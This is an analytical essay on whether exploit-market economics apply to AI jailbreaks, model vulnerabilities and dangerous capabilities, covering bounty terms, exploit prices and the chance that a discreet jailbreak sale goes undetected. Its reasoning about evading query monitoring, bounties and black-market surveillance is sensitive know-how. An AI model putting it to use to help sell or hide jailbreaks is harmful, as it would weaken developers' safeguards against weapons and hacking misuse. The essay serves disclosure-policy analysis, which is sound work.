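# What exploit markets suggest about incentives to withhold dangerous AI findings

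## The exploit trade and the AI findings compared with it

An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not permit, such as reading the messages on a stranger's phone. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. Spies and criminals want zero-days because no fix exists for them, and some pay for them.

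Someone who finds a zero-day can report it to the maker, publish it, sell it or keep it. Many makers run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report flaws. Reporting usually takes the form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, then publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Publishing straight away alerts users and attackers at the same moment. Finders who sell typically go to an exploit broker, a firm that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. Finders may also keep a flaw to use themselves, or because reporting it seems more trouble than it is worth. "Withholding" covers both selling to a broker and keeping the flaw, because in either case the people who could fix or manage the danger do not hear of it.

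Selling a flaw is not withholding it if the buyer tells the maker. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company TrendAI, buys flaws for this purpose. Some finders also lack a free choice. In China, regulation routes newly discovered vulnerabilities to a government ministry within 48 hours, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026).

People who probe AI systems face much the same four choices. They find ways around a chatbot's safeguards, security flaws in the products built around it, and model capabilities that could help someone do serious harm. Exploit buyers have drawn software flaws away from software makers. Whether buyers could also draw AI findings away from AI developers depends partly on how the exploit trade works and partly on how closely those findings resemble the goods sold in it.

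### Who sells and who buys

Most deals are secret, so the best evidence about the trade comes from leaks and prosecutions. In 2015 an intruder exposed the email archive of Hacking Team, an Italian firm that sold surveillance software to governments. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used the emails to reconstruct the firm's dealings with its suppliers. One of them, the Russian freelancer Vitaliy Toropov, sold the firm exploits for Flash, Adobe's browser plug-in, at roughly $35,000 to $45,000 each. Since 2011 Toropov had reported dozens of bugs through programmes that pass them on to software makers. His reports fell steeply towards the end of 2013, about when he began selling to Hacking Team. Tsyrklevich treats the timing only as a possible sign of undisclosed selling. One freelancer's record is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if a market were drawing finders away from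 disclosure.

Some sellers did not discover the exploits they sold. Peter Williams, a manager at the US defence contractor L3Harris, stole eight exploit components from the company between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, The Hacker News (2026) reported. The company had intended them only for the US government and selected allies. In February 2026 a US judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

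Governments are the most prominent buyers in the public record. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of leaks, court papers and press reports, lists $25.1 million in the US National Security Agency's 2013 budget for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. It also lists $900,000 that the FBI paid Azimuth Security for a way past one iPhone's passcode. Surveillance companies also buy exploits, and spread the cost of each one over many government customers. Ellis points out that most of these customers want access to somebody's messages or location rather than the bug itself, so a stolen password that gives the same access works just as well.

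### Why buyers want exclusivity and pay in stages

An exploit works until someone discovers the flaw and the maker fixes it. Every additional holder shortens that time, because any of them may use the exploit carelessly and get caught. Buyers therefore pay extra to be the only holder. Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one, and Tsyrklevich infers from this that the non-exclusive exploits went to several customers. Another broker took only 20% off the price of a Firefox exploit for a non-exclusive sale, so the premium evidently varies a good deal.

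Buyers and sellers of exploits cannot fully check each other. The buyer has to test the exploit before paying, so the seller hands over the secret on trust. The seller may have sold the same exploit elsewhere, and neither side knows whether the software's maker will soon fix the flaw. Buyers limit the risk of a fix by paying in stages. Hacking Team took three days to test Toropov's first exploit, paid about half at the start and the rest over the following two months, and owed nothing further if Adobe patched the flaw in the meantime.

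Toropov's sales show how much luck affected how long an exploit lasted. The first Flash exploit survived for almost eighteen months after the sale, while the third lasted less than a month and Toropov had to supply a free replacement. Brokers use similar terms for larger deals. Ellis cites a former broker, Maor Shwartz, whose firm released part of the money after about two weeks of validation and the rest over three to six months. Williams's written contracts with the Russian buyer also combined an initial payment with periodic payments for follow-on support, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Support is worth paying for because an ordinary software update can break an exploit even when the software's maker doesn't know the exploit exists.

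### What a phone exploit chain fetches

The most expensive products in the exploit trade are smartphone chains, which are sets of exploits that work in sequence to take over the device. A "zero-click" chain does this without the victim touching anything. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, announced its current price list in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* describes the terms. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which surveyed public price lists as of early 2026, still shows the same phone prices. Operation Zero and Advance Security Solutions, a newer Emirati firm, advertise far higher prices. Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web* mentions Advance's reported offer. Apple publishes its own reward table for people who report flaws to it.

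| Who pays | What for | Top published offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (bug bounty) | Zero-click iPhone chain, reported to Apple | $2 million before bonuses | Apple |
| Crowdfense | Zero-click iPhone chain | $5–7 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Zero-click Android chain | $5 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Zero-click chain delivered by text message | $9 million | SecurityWeek |
| Operation Zero | Tools to break into iPhone and Android devices | $20 million | The Hacker News |
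| Advance Security Solutions | Smartphone exploits | $20 million (reported) | Recorded Future |
| Zerodium (historical) | Zero-click chain, iPhone / Android | $2 million / $2.5 million | TrendAI |

On paper, Crowdfense offers two and a half to three and a half times Apple's basic reward for roughly the same achievement. Apple's bonuses narrow the gap. Apple pays double, or $4 million, for a chain that also defeats Lockdown Mode, an optional hardened setting. Rewards of $5 million or more also require a flaw in test software, and a flaw that exists only in a test release is of little use to a spy. A similar gap existed in 2016, when the broker Exodus Intelligence offered $500,000, two and a half times Apple's maximum of $200,000 (Fortune, 2016).

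Software makers have a reason not to match brokers' prices. Katie Moussouris, then at the bounty company HackerOne, told Fortune (2015) that a software company that did so might lose its own developers and testers, who could earn more by quitting to hunt for bounties. Apple has improved its terms by paying sooner. Under rules announced in October 2025, a finder who captures a built-in marker proving what the exploit can do gets paid once Apple has verified it, even before a fix is ready. This removes a risk that finders bear when a broker's customer pays in instalments, which is that the flaw will be patched before they have been paid in full.

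Brokers pay finders less than their advertised prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices* gives a rule of thumb that they pay 30–70% of the advertised maximum. The compilation is not perfectly reliable, since it lists as sales two deals that, on Tsyrklevich's reading of the emails, Hacking Team probably never completed. But if the rule is even roughly right, a finder would receive between $2.1 million and $4.9 million for an exploit listed at $7 million, and the low end is hardly more than Apple pays.

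Ellis compares Operation Zero's $20 million maximum with the Williams case, where $1.3 million for eight items comes to about $162,000 each. I would not rely on that comparison, because Williams sold components rather than complete exploit chains, and the US attorney put the proceeds at up to $4 million.

Another drawback of the two $20 million offers is that the US Treasury sanctioned both firms in February 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that US persons generally may not do business with anyone the Treasury designated.

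### Three kinds of AI finding

An AI finding is any discovery about an AI system that could help someone do harm. There are three kinds, and they differ most in who could address them.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user might find a wording that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, which it would otherwise refuse to do. A narrow jailbreak works on a few such requests, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. The developer can respond by retraining the model, adding filters that screen questions and answers, or closing the user's account. These responses depend on the developer running the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot change copies that have already been downloaded.

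A model vulnerability is a flaw in a model or the system around it that exposes data, tools, accounts or the model's weights. For example, a stranger might be able to induce an assistant with access to a user's mailbox to forward private emails. This kind of finding is the closest to an ordinary exploit. The developer, or the company that built the faulty connection between model and mailbox, can often fix it with ordinary engineering. The Hacker News reported that, according to the US Treasury, the exploit broker Operation Zero sought ways to extract personal data that people upload to AI applications.

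A dangerous capability is anything a model can do that would materially help someone cause serious harm, whether or not its developer knows about it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. An essay from the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reports that a scan of OpenBSD, an operating system known for unusually strong security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that was 27 years old.

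Nobody could patch Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws the way Adobe patched Flash. Fixing a bug corrects the place where a program departs from what its programmers intended and leaves the rest alone. But Mythos Preview's skill draws on the same ability to read and write code that makes the model useful, and defenders looking for flaws to fix ask it for nearly the same work as attackers do. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests, but the capability remains, and a jailbreak may bring it out. Trying to train the skill away risks removing useful abilities too.

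Anthropic instead restricted the model to twelve partner organisations and more than forty others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own products first. The repairs had to be made in other people's software, and at the time of the announcement fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found had a patch. Restricting access also only delays the risk, since Anthropic expected equivalent capabilities to spread within six to eighteen months, a window that opened in October 2026.

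### What AI bug-finding does to exploit prices

AI models that find flaws are already changing the exploit trade, though their effect on top prices is unclear. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, argues that a zero-day in software that AI systems scan heavily is now only a "half-day", meaning that the maker does not yet know about it but a buyer must assume that someone's model has found it or soon will. Apple's record fits this argument. Its iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities, some of them credited to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Apple has also had to limit how many reports each finder may submit, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Oversupply can lower prices. In 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for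 one type of iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $1 million because, its founder told 9to5Mac (2019), researchers had flooded the market. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, argues instead that AI makes common bugs worthless and rare ones more expensive, and points to broker offers of up to $9 million. But those offers match Crowdfense's 2024 list, so they are weak evidence of the effect of 2026 models, and Vlcek's company sells AI bug-finding. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a better reason to doubt that prices will collapse. Buyers pay high prices for reliable, exclusive exploit chains, and a model that produces suspected bugs cheaply does not necessarily produce those. Even if list prices hold, sellers lose money when their exploits stop working sooner. Under Toropov's terms, a flaw that the maker patches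 within the first month earns only about half the agreed price.

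## Economic reasoning: when a finding is worth selling, and where AI differs from software

### The finder's choice

Suppose a finder cares about money, reputation and conscience, and has to choose between reporting a finding to the developer and selling it. Reporting wins when

*a* × *B* + *C* > (1 − *d*) × *P* − *L* − *M*

On the left, *B* is the advertised bounty and *a* is the chance that the programme pays it. *C* is what the credit is worth to the finder, for instance through a conference talk or a job offer. On the right, *P* is the price a buyer has agreed to, and *d* is the share of it that the finder expects to lose because the buyer cheats or a repair cancels the later instalments. *L* is the expected legal cost. *M* is the moral cost, meaning the sum the finder would give up to avoid helping this buyer.

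An example with invented numbers illustrates the inequality. A finder has a jailbreak that qualifies for a $24,000 bounty, puts the chance of payment at 50%, and values the credit at $10,000, so reporting is worth $22,000. A buyer offers $60,000, but the finder expects to lose 40% of it. After subtracting $10,000 for legal risk and $5,000 for conscience, selling is worth $21,000, so the finder slightly prefers to report. If the chance of payment drops to 25%, reporting is worth $16,000 and the finder sells, even though the bounty and the buyer's offer haven't changed.

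The chance of payment is a problem for jailbreaks. Google had left them out of its bug bounty programme, so *a* is zero there. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains why. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but its staff found it hard to tell whether two jailbreaks were the same. Reports about AI products were also hard to reproduce, because the same input may not give the same response twice. When staff failed to reproduce a problem, they could not tell whether the report was wrong or the behaviour occurred only about once in a hundred attempts.

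The inequality leaves out a third outcome, in which the finder does nothing. Writing a good report takes hours, and if the bounty and credit aren't worth that time and no acceptable buyer exists, the finder is better off staying silent. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study of the exploit trade for the research organisation RAND, lists several reasons why researchers keep software flaws to themselves. Some find a particular company's disclosure process too troublesome, and some circles frown on public disclosure. Others may be saving a flaw for a contest with a large prize, though people in the trade disagree about whether this happens. So even if nobody will pay for AI findings, developers won't necessarily hear about them.

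The best evidence that bounty size matters comes from Google's ordinary software programme. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its top rewards, which had hardly changed since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the vulnerabilities Google received before and after the change. The monthly total rose by about 13, or 37%, but the evidence that higher rewards caused this overall rise was inconclusive. The response was strong for the most valuable bugs. Part of it came from veterans who switched to better-paid targets and part from a few highly productive newcomers, though the number of newcomers did not grow.

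That is good evidence that money redirects skilled people, but weaker evidence that it keeps them away from brokers, since the newcomers may have left another company's bounty programme, where rewards had stayed the same.

A bounty can also reduce sales even if it persuades no seller to report instead. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models discovery as a race in which only the first finder gains anything. Bounties for severe flaws draw more effort from hackers who report, so these hackers more often find the flaws before malicious ones do. Buyers who expect more people to be searching also expect a flaw to stay secret for less time, so they offer less for it. A higher bounty therefore raises the left side of the inequality and lowers the right.

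### Value per day times shelf life

In a simple model, a finding is worth to a buyer its value per day of use multiplied by the number of days it is likely to keep working. *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020) uses a more general version, in which the daily value can change over time and the buyer adds it up from the purchase until the fix. The paper assumes that an exploit becomes worthless to every attacker as soon as one defender, normally the software's maker, obtains it.

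Ablon and Bogart supply the best-known figures for how long exploits last. They obtained records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a single source, which they call BUSBY, and could use 127 of them to study lifespan. They counted an exploit as dead once somebody else had publicly disclosed the flaw it used. Because many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They estimated an average life of 2,521 days, or 6.9 years. A quarter of exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, half were dead by 5.07 years, and a quarter survived beyond 9.5 years.

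If a developer fixes a jailbreak in ten days, and a day of using it is worth as much as a day of using the exploit, then the jailbreak is worth 10/2,521 as much as the exploit, or about 1/250. If the exploit sold for $1 million, the jailbreak would sell for about $4,000.

Both lifespans in that calculation are open to challenge. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the RAND dataset is small and perhaps unusual, and that public disclosure is not the same as secret rediscovery by a rival spy agency. The average also comes mostly from exploits that BUSBY's own researchers found. BUSBY bought nine from outsiders, and the seven that died had lasted only 521 days on average. That figure is closer to what a customer gets from a freelancer, though it is bound to be too low because it counts only exploits that have already died. Some sellers instead lease exploits, typically for about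 two years, in which case the customer is paying for 730 days and the exploit's lifespan beyond that doesn't matter.

The ten days are even less certain. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections on models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It says that adjusting the filters often takes one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a deeper weakness could take weeks or months to address. Those periods begin when Anthropic learns of the problem, while a jailbreak's shelf life also includes the time before that.

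The table shows a jailbreak's value as a percentage of an exploit's, still assuming that a day's use of each is worth the same.

| The jailbreak works for | Average exploit (2,521 days) | Two-year lease (730 days) | Exploit bought from an outsider (521 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 60 days | 2.4% | 8% | 12% |
| 11 months | 13% | 46% | 64% |

A hole that nobody notices could realistically stay open for eleven months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for that long. The gap affected conversations on a system that outside contractors used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because the filters were off, an outsider would not have needed a jailbreak, but would have needed a job with one of the contractors.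 Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got such a job before April 2026.

Anthropic later had a model search the affected conversations for harmful biology, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. So a hole can stay open for most of a year, apparently without anyone exploiting it. A buyer who knew of one would have had something worth far more than 1/250 of an exploit.

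The assumption of equal daily value is the hardest to defend. A spy reading someone's messages learns something new each day and loses access when the exploit fails. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get instructions can keep them after it stops working. For this buyer, the jailbreak is worth a lot if it lasts long enough to get the instructions, and additional days add almost nothing.

Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If so, a ten-day jailbreak is worth little to that person, and one that lasts a year is worth hardly more than one that lasts six months. But Anthropic also concedes that someone might get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without the model. In that case ten days is enough, and 1/250 is a serious underestimate. The multiplication works best for buyers with a continuing need, such as a criminal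 group that uses a model every working day.

### What lowers the price of a jailbreak

A jailbreak's shelf life is short partly because the developer of a hosted model can disable it for every customer at once by changing a filter on its own servers. A software maker has to wait for customers to install its patch, so an exploit can keep some of its value long after a fix exists. Ablon and Bogart mention that nearly a million machines were still infected with the Conficker worm six years after its discovery.

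The developer of a hosted model also handles every query, so anyone using a jailbreak has to send it to the company with the most interest in stopping it. A software exploit runs on the victim's device, where the software's maker rarely sees it. Exploit researchers told Ablon and Bogart that their exploits mostly stopped working because of routine changes to the code, and less often because someone else found the flaw. None of them thought a customer's use had exposed an exploit, though they didn't know what their customers did with the exploits.

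If monitoring catches each query with probability *q*, and each query is an independent chance of getting caught, a jailbreak survives *N* queries with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. Its chance of surviving fifty queries is 61% if *q* is 1%, but only 8% if *q* is 5%. These figures are probably too pessimistic for the buyer, because a monitor that misses one query is likely to miss similar ones. Still, heavy use shortens a jailbreak's life, so a buyer who gets more value from it each day will have fewer days to use it.

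Jailbreaks may also be too plentiful to sell for much. Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour in a typical exploit at about $30,000, assuming a month to find the flaw, 22 days to build the exploit and a salary of $150,000. They concluded that high prices reflect scarcity and usefulness more than labour. Exploits stay scarce because outsiders seldom find the same flaw. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection Ablon and Bogart studied.

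Jailbreaks look different. Brown and Jaycox suggest that any model may have infinitely many. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A buyer with a team that good would have little reason to pay more for a jailbreak than the team's wages for finding one. Most buyers don't have such a team and might pay much more.

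Open-weight models further limit the price of a jailbreak. Pesoli and colleagues include substitutes among the things that determine a finding's value, and someone who wants forbidden answers can download a model and remove its safeguards instead. A sensible buyer would therefore pay at most the extra value of the hosted model, plus whatever the jailbreak saves in hardware and effort. If a downloaded model would do 80% of the job, the jailbreak is worth only the remaining 20% plus those savings. A phone exploit has no equivalent substitute, because only the target's phone or accounts hold the target's messages.

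These substitutes also limit how long a jailbreak stays valuable. A jailbreak loses most of its value once a downloadable model can do the same work, even if the developer never notices the jailbreak. Anthropic expected capabilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread within six to eighteen months, and a jailbreak of that model could hardly have stayed valuable for much longer. A price that is low for this reason isn't reassuring, though, because it means buyers can get the dangerous help elsewhere.

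Governments, the richest customers in the exploit trade, may not need jailbreaks. They buy phone exploits to get access that the phone's owner and maker won't give them, but AI developers do give some customers access with fewer restrictions. Anthropic, for example, switches off its real-time filters for users who have a legitimate need and pass a manual check. A government on good terms with a developer might be able to ask for this kind of access instead of buying a jailbreak.

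Anthropic (2026) counts suspected state-sponsored groups among those it has caught misusing its models. This shows demand from governments that developers refuse to serve, though it doesn't show that any of them bought a jailbreak. They could also get past the filters without a jailbreak by using an access key stolen from an exempt customer. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for stolen keys on the market.

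The legal position also makes selling less attractive. Companies that sell exploits to governments often operate within the law, and Ablon and Bogart found that some of them consider themselves a legitimate market. Jailbreak sellers don't have those governments as customers, so a larger share of their buyers intend to commit crimes. Someone who knowingly sells to a person planning a chemical attack risks prosecution for helping. Such buyers are also more likely to cheat, and most finders would need a great deal of money to set aside their moral objections to the sale. These factors raise *d*, *L* and *M* in the inequality.

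### What raises the price, and what makes a sale awkward

Some jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, and these should be worth more because the buyer has more models to choose from and, if one developer repairs the problem, the others may not have. In the model by Guo and colleagues, a single informed defender ends the value of an exploit for everybody. Several defenders would have to act to end the value of a jailbreak that transfers, unless they share what they know. However, Brown and Jaycox note that even closely related models can respond differently to the same query, so a buyer would have to test each one. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models may also qualify for five bounties, which gives its holder more reason to report it.

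Proving that a jailbreak works is easier in one respect than proving that a software exploit works. An exploit seller has to reveal the secret before the buyer pays, because buyers can't otherwise tell whether they already have it. Guo and colleagues propose solving this by showing the exploit to all the attackers and then charging them to delay its disclosure to the software's maker, with larger payments buying longer delays.

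A jailbreak seller could instead answer a few of the buyer's own questions and keep the method hidden. That would reduce the risk of theft, but it wouldn't prove the jailbreak works, because the answers might have come from an open-weight model. A buyer who needs the information may also not know enough to judge it. Buyers have no standard severity rating to rely on either. Anthropic points out that the industry hasn't agreed on one for jailbreaks, whereas software companies routinely grade flaws by severity and set their bounties accordingly.

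Dangerous capabilities are much harder to sell. Guo and colleagues assume that a seller can say what an exploit achieves without revealing how it works. That assumption often holds for jailbreaks, but telling someone that a public model can do a particular dangerous thing gives away most of the secret, because the buyer can then ask the model. Unless getting the model to do it takes unusual skill, the finder can report the capability, use it or keep quiet about it, but has very little to sell.

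Exclusivity should matter even more for jailbreaks than for exploits, because every extra user sends more queries past the same monitors. But exclusivity is hard to guarantee, since a prompt is just text that the seller can copy at no cost. Even with exploits, some sellers told Ablon and Bogart that they couldn't enforce restrictions on what customers did, and one team complained that brokers had resold its work to several parties.

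Selling a finding openly makes it even harder to keep secret. The *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, describes offers of alleged jailbreaks on the messaging service Telegram. An AI developer can read such offers just as ZeroFox did.

Some sellers seem to have adapted by charging for a steady supply. Group-IB, another security company, describes a vendor that sells jailbreak templates by subscription and released a new version within weeks of the old one attracting attention. Toropov offered Hacking Team something similar on a small scale by replacing an exploit that had stopped working. Under a subscription, how long any one jailbreak works matters less than the seller's ability to find the next, so after a quick repair the customer loses a few days or weeks of use and the seller may lose no income.

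### Model vulnerabilities are closer to ordinary exploits

Most of these discounts apply to jailbreaks but fit model vulnerabilities less well. According to Brown and Jaycox, a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. A flaw that lets a stranger read the emails an assistant handles gives the buyer access to somebody else's information, as a phone exploit does. The buyer can't get that access by downloading an open-weight model.

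Bug-buying channels already handle such flaws. Trend Micro reports that AI products were among the targets at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest the Zero Day Initiative held in May 2026. During the first year of Google's AI bounty programme, which excluded jailbreaks, about one report in six led a product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox say this was similar to the rate across Google's other bounty programmes. Someone who finds a model vulnerability therefore has somewhere to report it and a reasonable idea of how the process works, and a broker would recognise it as something to sell.

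How long an AI exploit stays useful depends on where the flaw is. A developer can immediately fix a flaw in a service it runs for everyone, but some customers will be slow to update software they install themselves, such as a tool connecting a model to a company's files. Reliability is a bigger problem than with most exploits, because an attack that works through a model's response to text may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Buyers who want dependable access will pay less for an unreliable exploit.

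Attackers also have cheaper options. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon figures showing that attackers first got in by misusing login details in 22% of breaches and by exploiting software flaws in 20%. They argue that attackers take the cheapest reliable route, which for an AI account may again be a stolen password.

A vulnerability that exposes a model's weights is an exception to almost everything above. The buyer needs it to work only once, because a copy of the weights is effectively a private open-weight model that the developer can't monitor or repair. Multiplying a daily value by the flaw's shelf life would greatly understate its value, because the flaw is worth as much as the stolen model for as long as the model remains useful. Anthropic considers such a theft very difficult for the vast majority of attackers. States are the most likely to manage it, and they are also the customers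 that can best afford to pay a broker. Of all the findings considered here, this one could most plausibly sell for about as much as a phone exploit chain.

### Anthropic's case against a black market, and the single discreet buyer

In its 2025 report, Anthropic considered whether a malicious person might buy a jailbreak. The report lists several ways someone could get sustained help with a weapon. One of them, "threat variant 3", is buying an effective universal jailbreak that isn't public, for example on a black market. Anthropic argues that this would require several conditions to hold together, which it considers unlikely.

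The seller would need to find the jailbreak well before the many other people looking for jailbreaks, including those in Anthropic's bounty programme. The seller would then have to sell only to people who wouldn't reveal it to Anthropic, though any of them could claim a bounty of up to $26,000 by doing so. That probably means a small group of customers, and the malicious person would have to be one of them. Buying on a black market would also increase the risk of detection.

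The argument is convincing when the seller has many customers. Suppose each customer has a 10% chance of passing the jailbreak to the developer, whether for money, out of conscience or through carelessness. The chance that it stays secret is about 0.5% with fifty customers, 35% with ten and 90% with one. Selling to a select group is normal in the exploit trade, and one research group told Ablon and Bogart that it sold to only three or four organisations. Anthropic, however, treats a select group of purchasers as an extra condition that makes the danger less likely.

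A buyer who has paid $100,000 for a jailbreak, and still expects it to be worth that much, won't report it for a $26,000 bounty. The seller is a greater risk to the buyer, because the seller could take the buyer's money and then report the jailbreak to collect the bounty as well. Exploit buyers deal with this by paying in stages. As long as the unpaid part of the price is larger than the bounty, and the seller expects to receive it, the seller does better by staying quiet.

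Staged payment works badly for a jailbreak that may last only ten days. A seller who expects a quick repair will want all the money upfront, which leaves the buyer with no protection if the seller then reports the jailbreak to Anthropic for the bounty. The bounty can therefore spoil a deal even when it is much smaller than the sale price, provided that jailbreaks don't last long. If both sides expected a jailbreak to survive for months, they could agree to staged payments like those Hacking Team gave Toropov, and this part of Anthropic's argument would be much weaker.

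The risk of detection also depends on how the sale takes place. A newcomer asking around on criminal forums may attract attention from the firms that Anthropic pays to monitor those forums. They are much less likely to notice a private sale through an existing contact. If a broker handles the sale, the finder may not even know who the final customer is, which makes the legal and moral problems easier to ignore. The buyer still has to use the jailbreak on Anthropic's servers, so query monitoring remains a serious obstacle, and it is probably a better defence against a discreet buyer than either the bounty or the surveillance of black markets.

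Anthropic said it would look for signs, particularly on black markets, that jailbreaks were worth more than the bounty it paid. It listed raising the bounty as a possible response but did not commit to it. However, a discreet sale leaves hardly any such signs. Anthropic could find many cheap jailbreaks on public forums, conclude that the bounty was generous, and never learn of an expensive private sale.

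Anthropic may still be right about weapons, for a reason it doesn't give. Governments are the buyers best able to arrange a secret purchase, but a government that wants chemical or biological weapons can usually employ scientists instead. A lone attacker would gain much more from a model's help but is unlikely to know anyone selling a good jailbreak or to have the money to buy one. Wealthy groups without scientific expertise and states with a weak scientific base would be exceptions.

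Anthropic's 2025 argument dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it gives no reason to think a quiet sale of a jailbreak that unlocks a model's hacking abilities is unlikely. State-sponsored hackers already misuse hosted models, and governments already know how to buy exploits through intermediaries. Those governments could buy such a jailbreak from the people they already deal with.

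## What AI developers pay for findings, and on what terms

Only Anthropic and OpenAI, among the leading AI developers, give outsiders a definite way to report a jailbreak, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. Both companies pay for universal jailbreaks that get a model to give information about biological weapons. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, but doesn't pay for them. A government could buy this kind of jailbreak most easily, through its existing contacts.

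Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the terms of the company's biology bounty. OpenAI launched a safety bounty in March (OpenAI, 2026) and announced its current biology bounty separately in July (OpenAI, 2026). Quinn reported the safety bounty's top payment for the news site DIGIT. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company's security rewards as of November. The figure for Google's maximum payment comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

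| Programme | What qualifies | Highest payment | Entry and secrecy | Who grades | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants; non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic, on an internal rubric | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, hacking | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that unlock hacking help | Nothing | Anyone; no non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
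| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants; non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI, on an unpublished rubric | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls; not jailbreaks | $7,500 | Public | OpenAI | Quinn |
| OpenAI, security | Software flaws; not jailbreaks | $172,000 with bonuses | Public; confidential until OpenAI agrees to release | OpenAI | Pogorelec |
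| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI systems, data leaks, model theft; not jailbreaks | $20,000 | Public | Google | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |

### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current filters. It pays up to $35,000 for each new technique that gets detailed answers across a wide range of questions. Staff score the answers for detail and accuracy, and the company sets payment on a sliding scale at its sole discretion, so a technique that gets past the filters but produces vague answers may earn much less.

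The maximum reward has more than doubled since August 2024, when Anthropic offered $15,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The current programme covers only biology, while the 2024 one also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and cybersecurity.

OpenAI first ran its biology bounties as short campaigns. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a top prize of $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten test questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the campaign into an ongoing private programme.

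The GPT-5.5 campaign reserved its $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. If ten equally good teams had entered and one was certain to succeed, each would have earned $2,500 on average, which is poor pay for weeks of skilled work. When OpenAI raised the reward, it did not repeat the condition that only the first jailbreak would be paid. Anthropic pays for each novel jailbreak, so a second team with a different technique can still be paid.

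Neither company offers a set reward for discovering a dangerous capability. They supply the dangerous questions themselves and pay people for getting past the safeguards. Any payment for noticing a harmful capability that nobody thought to test for would be discretionary. OpenAI may pay case by case for other problems under its safety bounty, but it asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which rarely exist for a capability.

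### The unpaid programme for hacking jailbreaks

Anthropic set up its programme for jailbreaks that enable hacking after the US government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. The terms are much more open than those for biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

They attribute the contrast to outside pressure rather than to a difference in danger, since the suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to show it had a credible process. That is plausible, but the subject matter may also contribute. Much of what a model can do in cybersecurity is useful to defenders, and Anthropic deliberately allows some of it. Anthropic has less to lose from public discussion of a hacking jailbreak than of one involving biological weapons.

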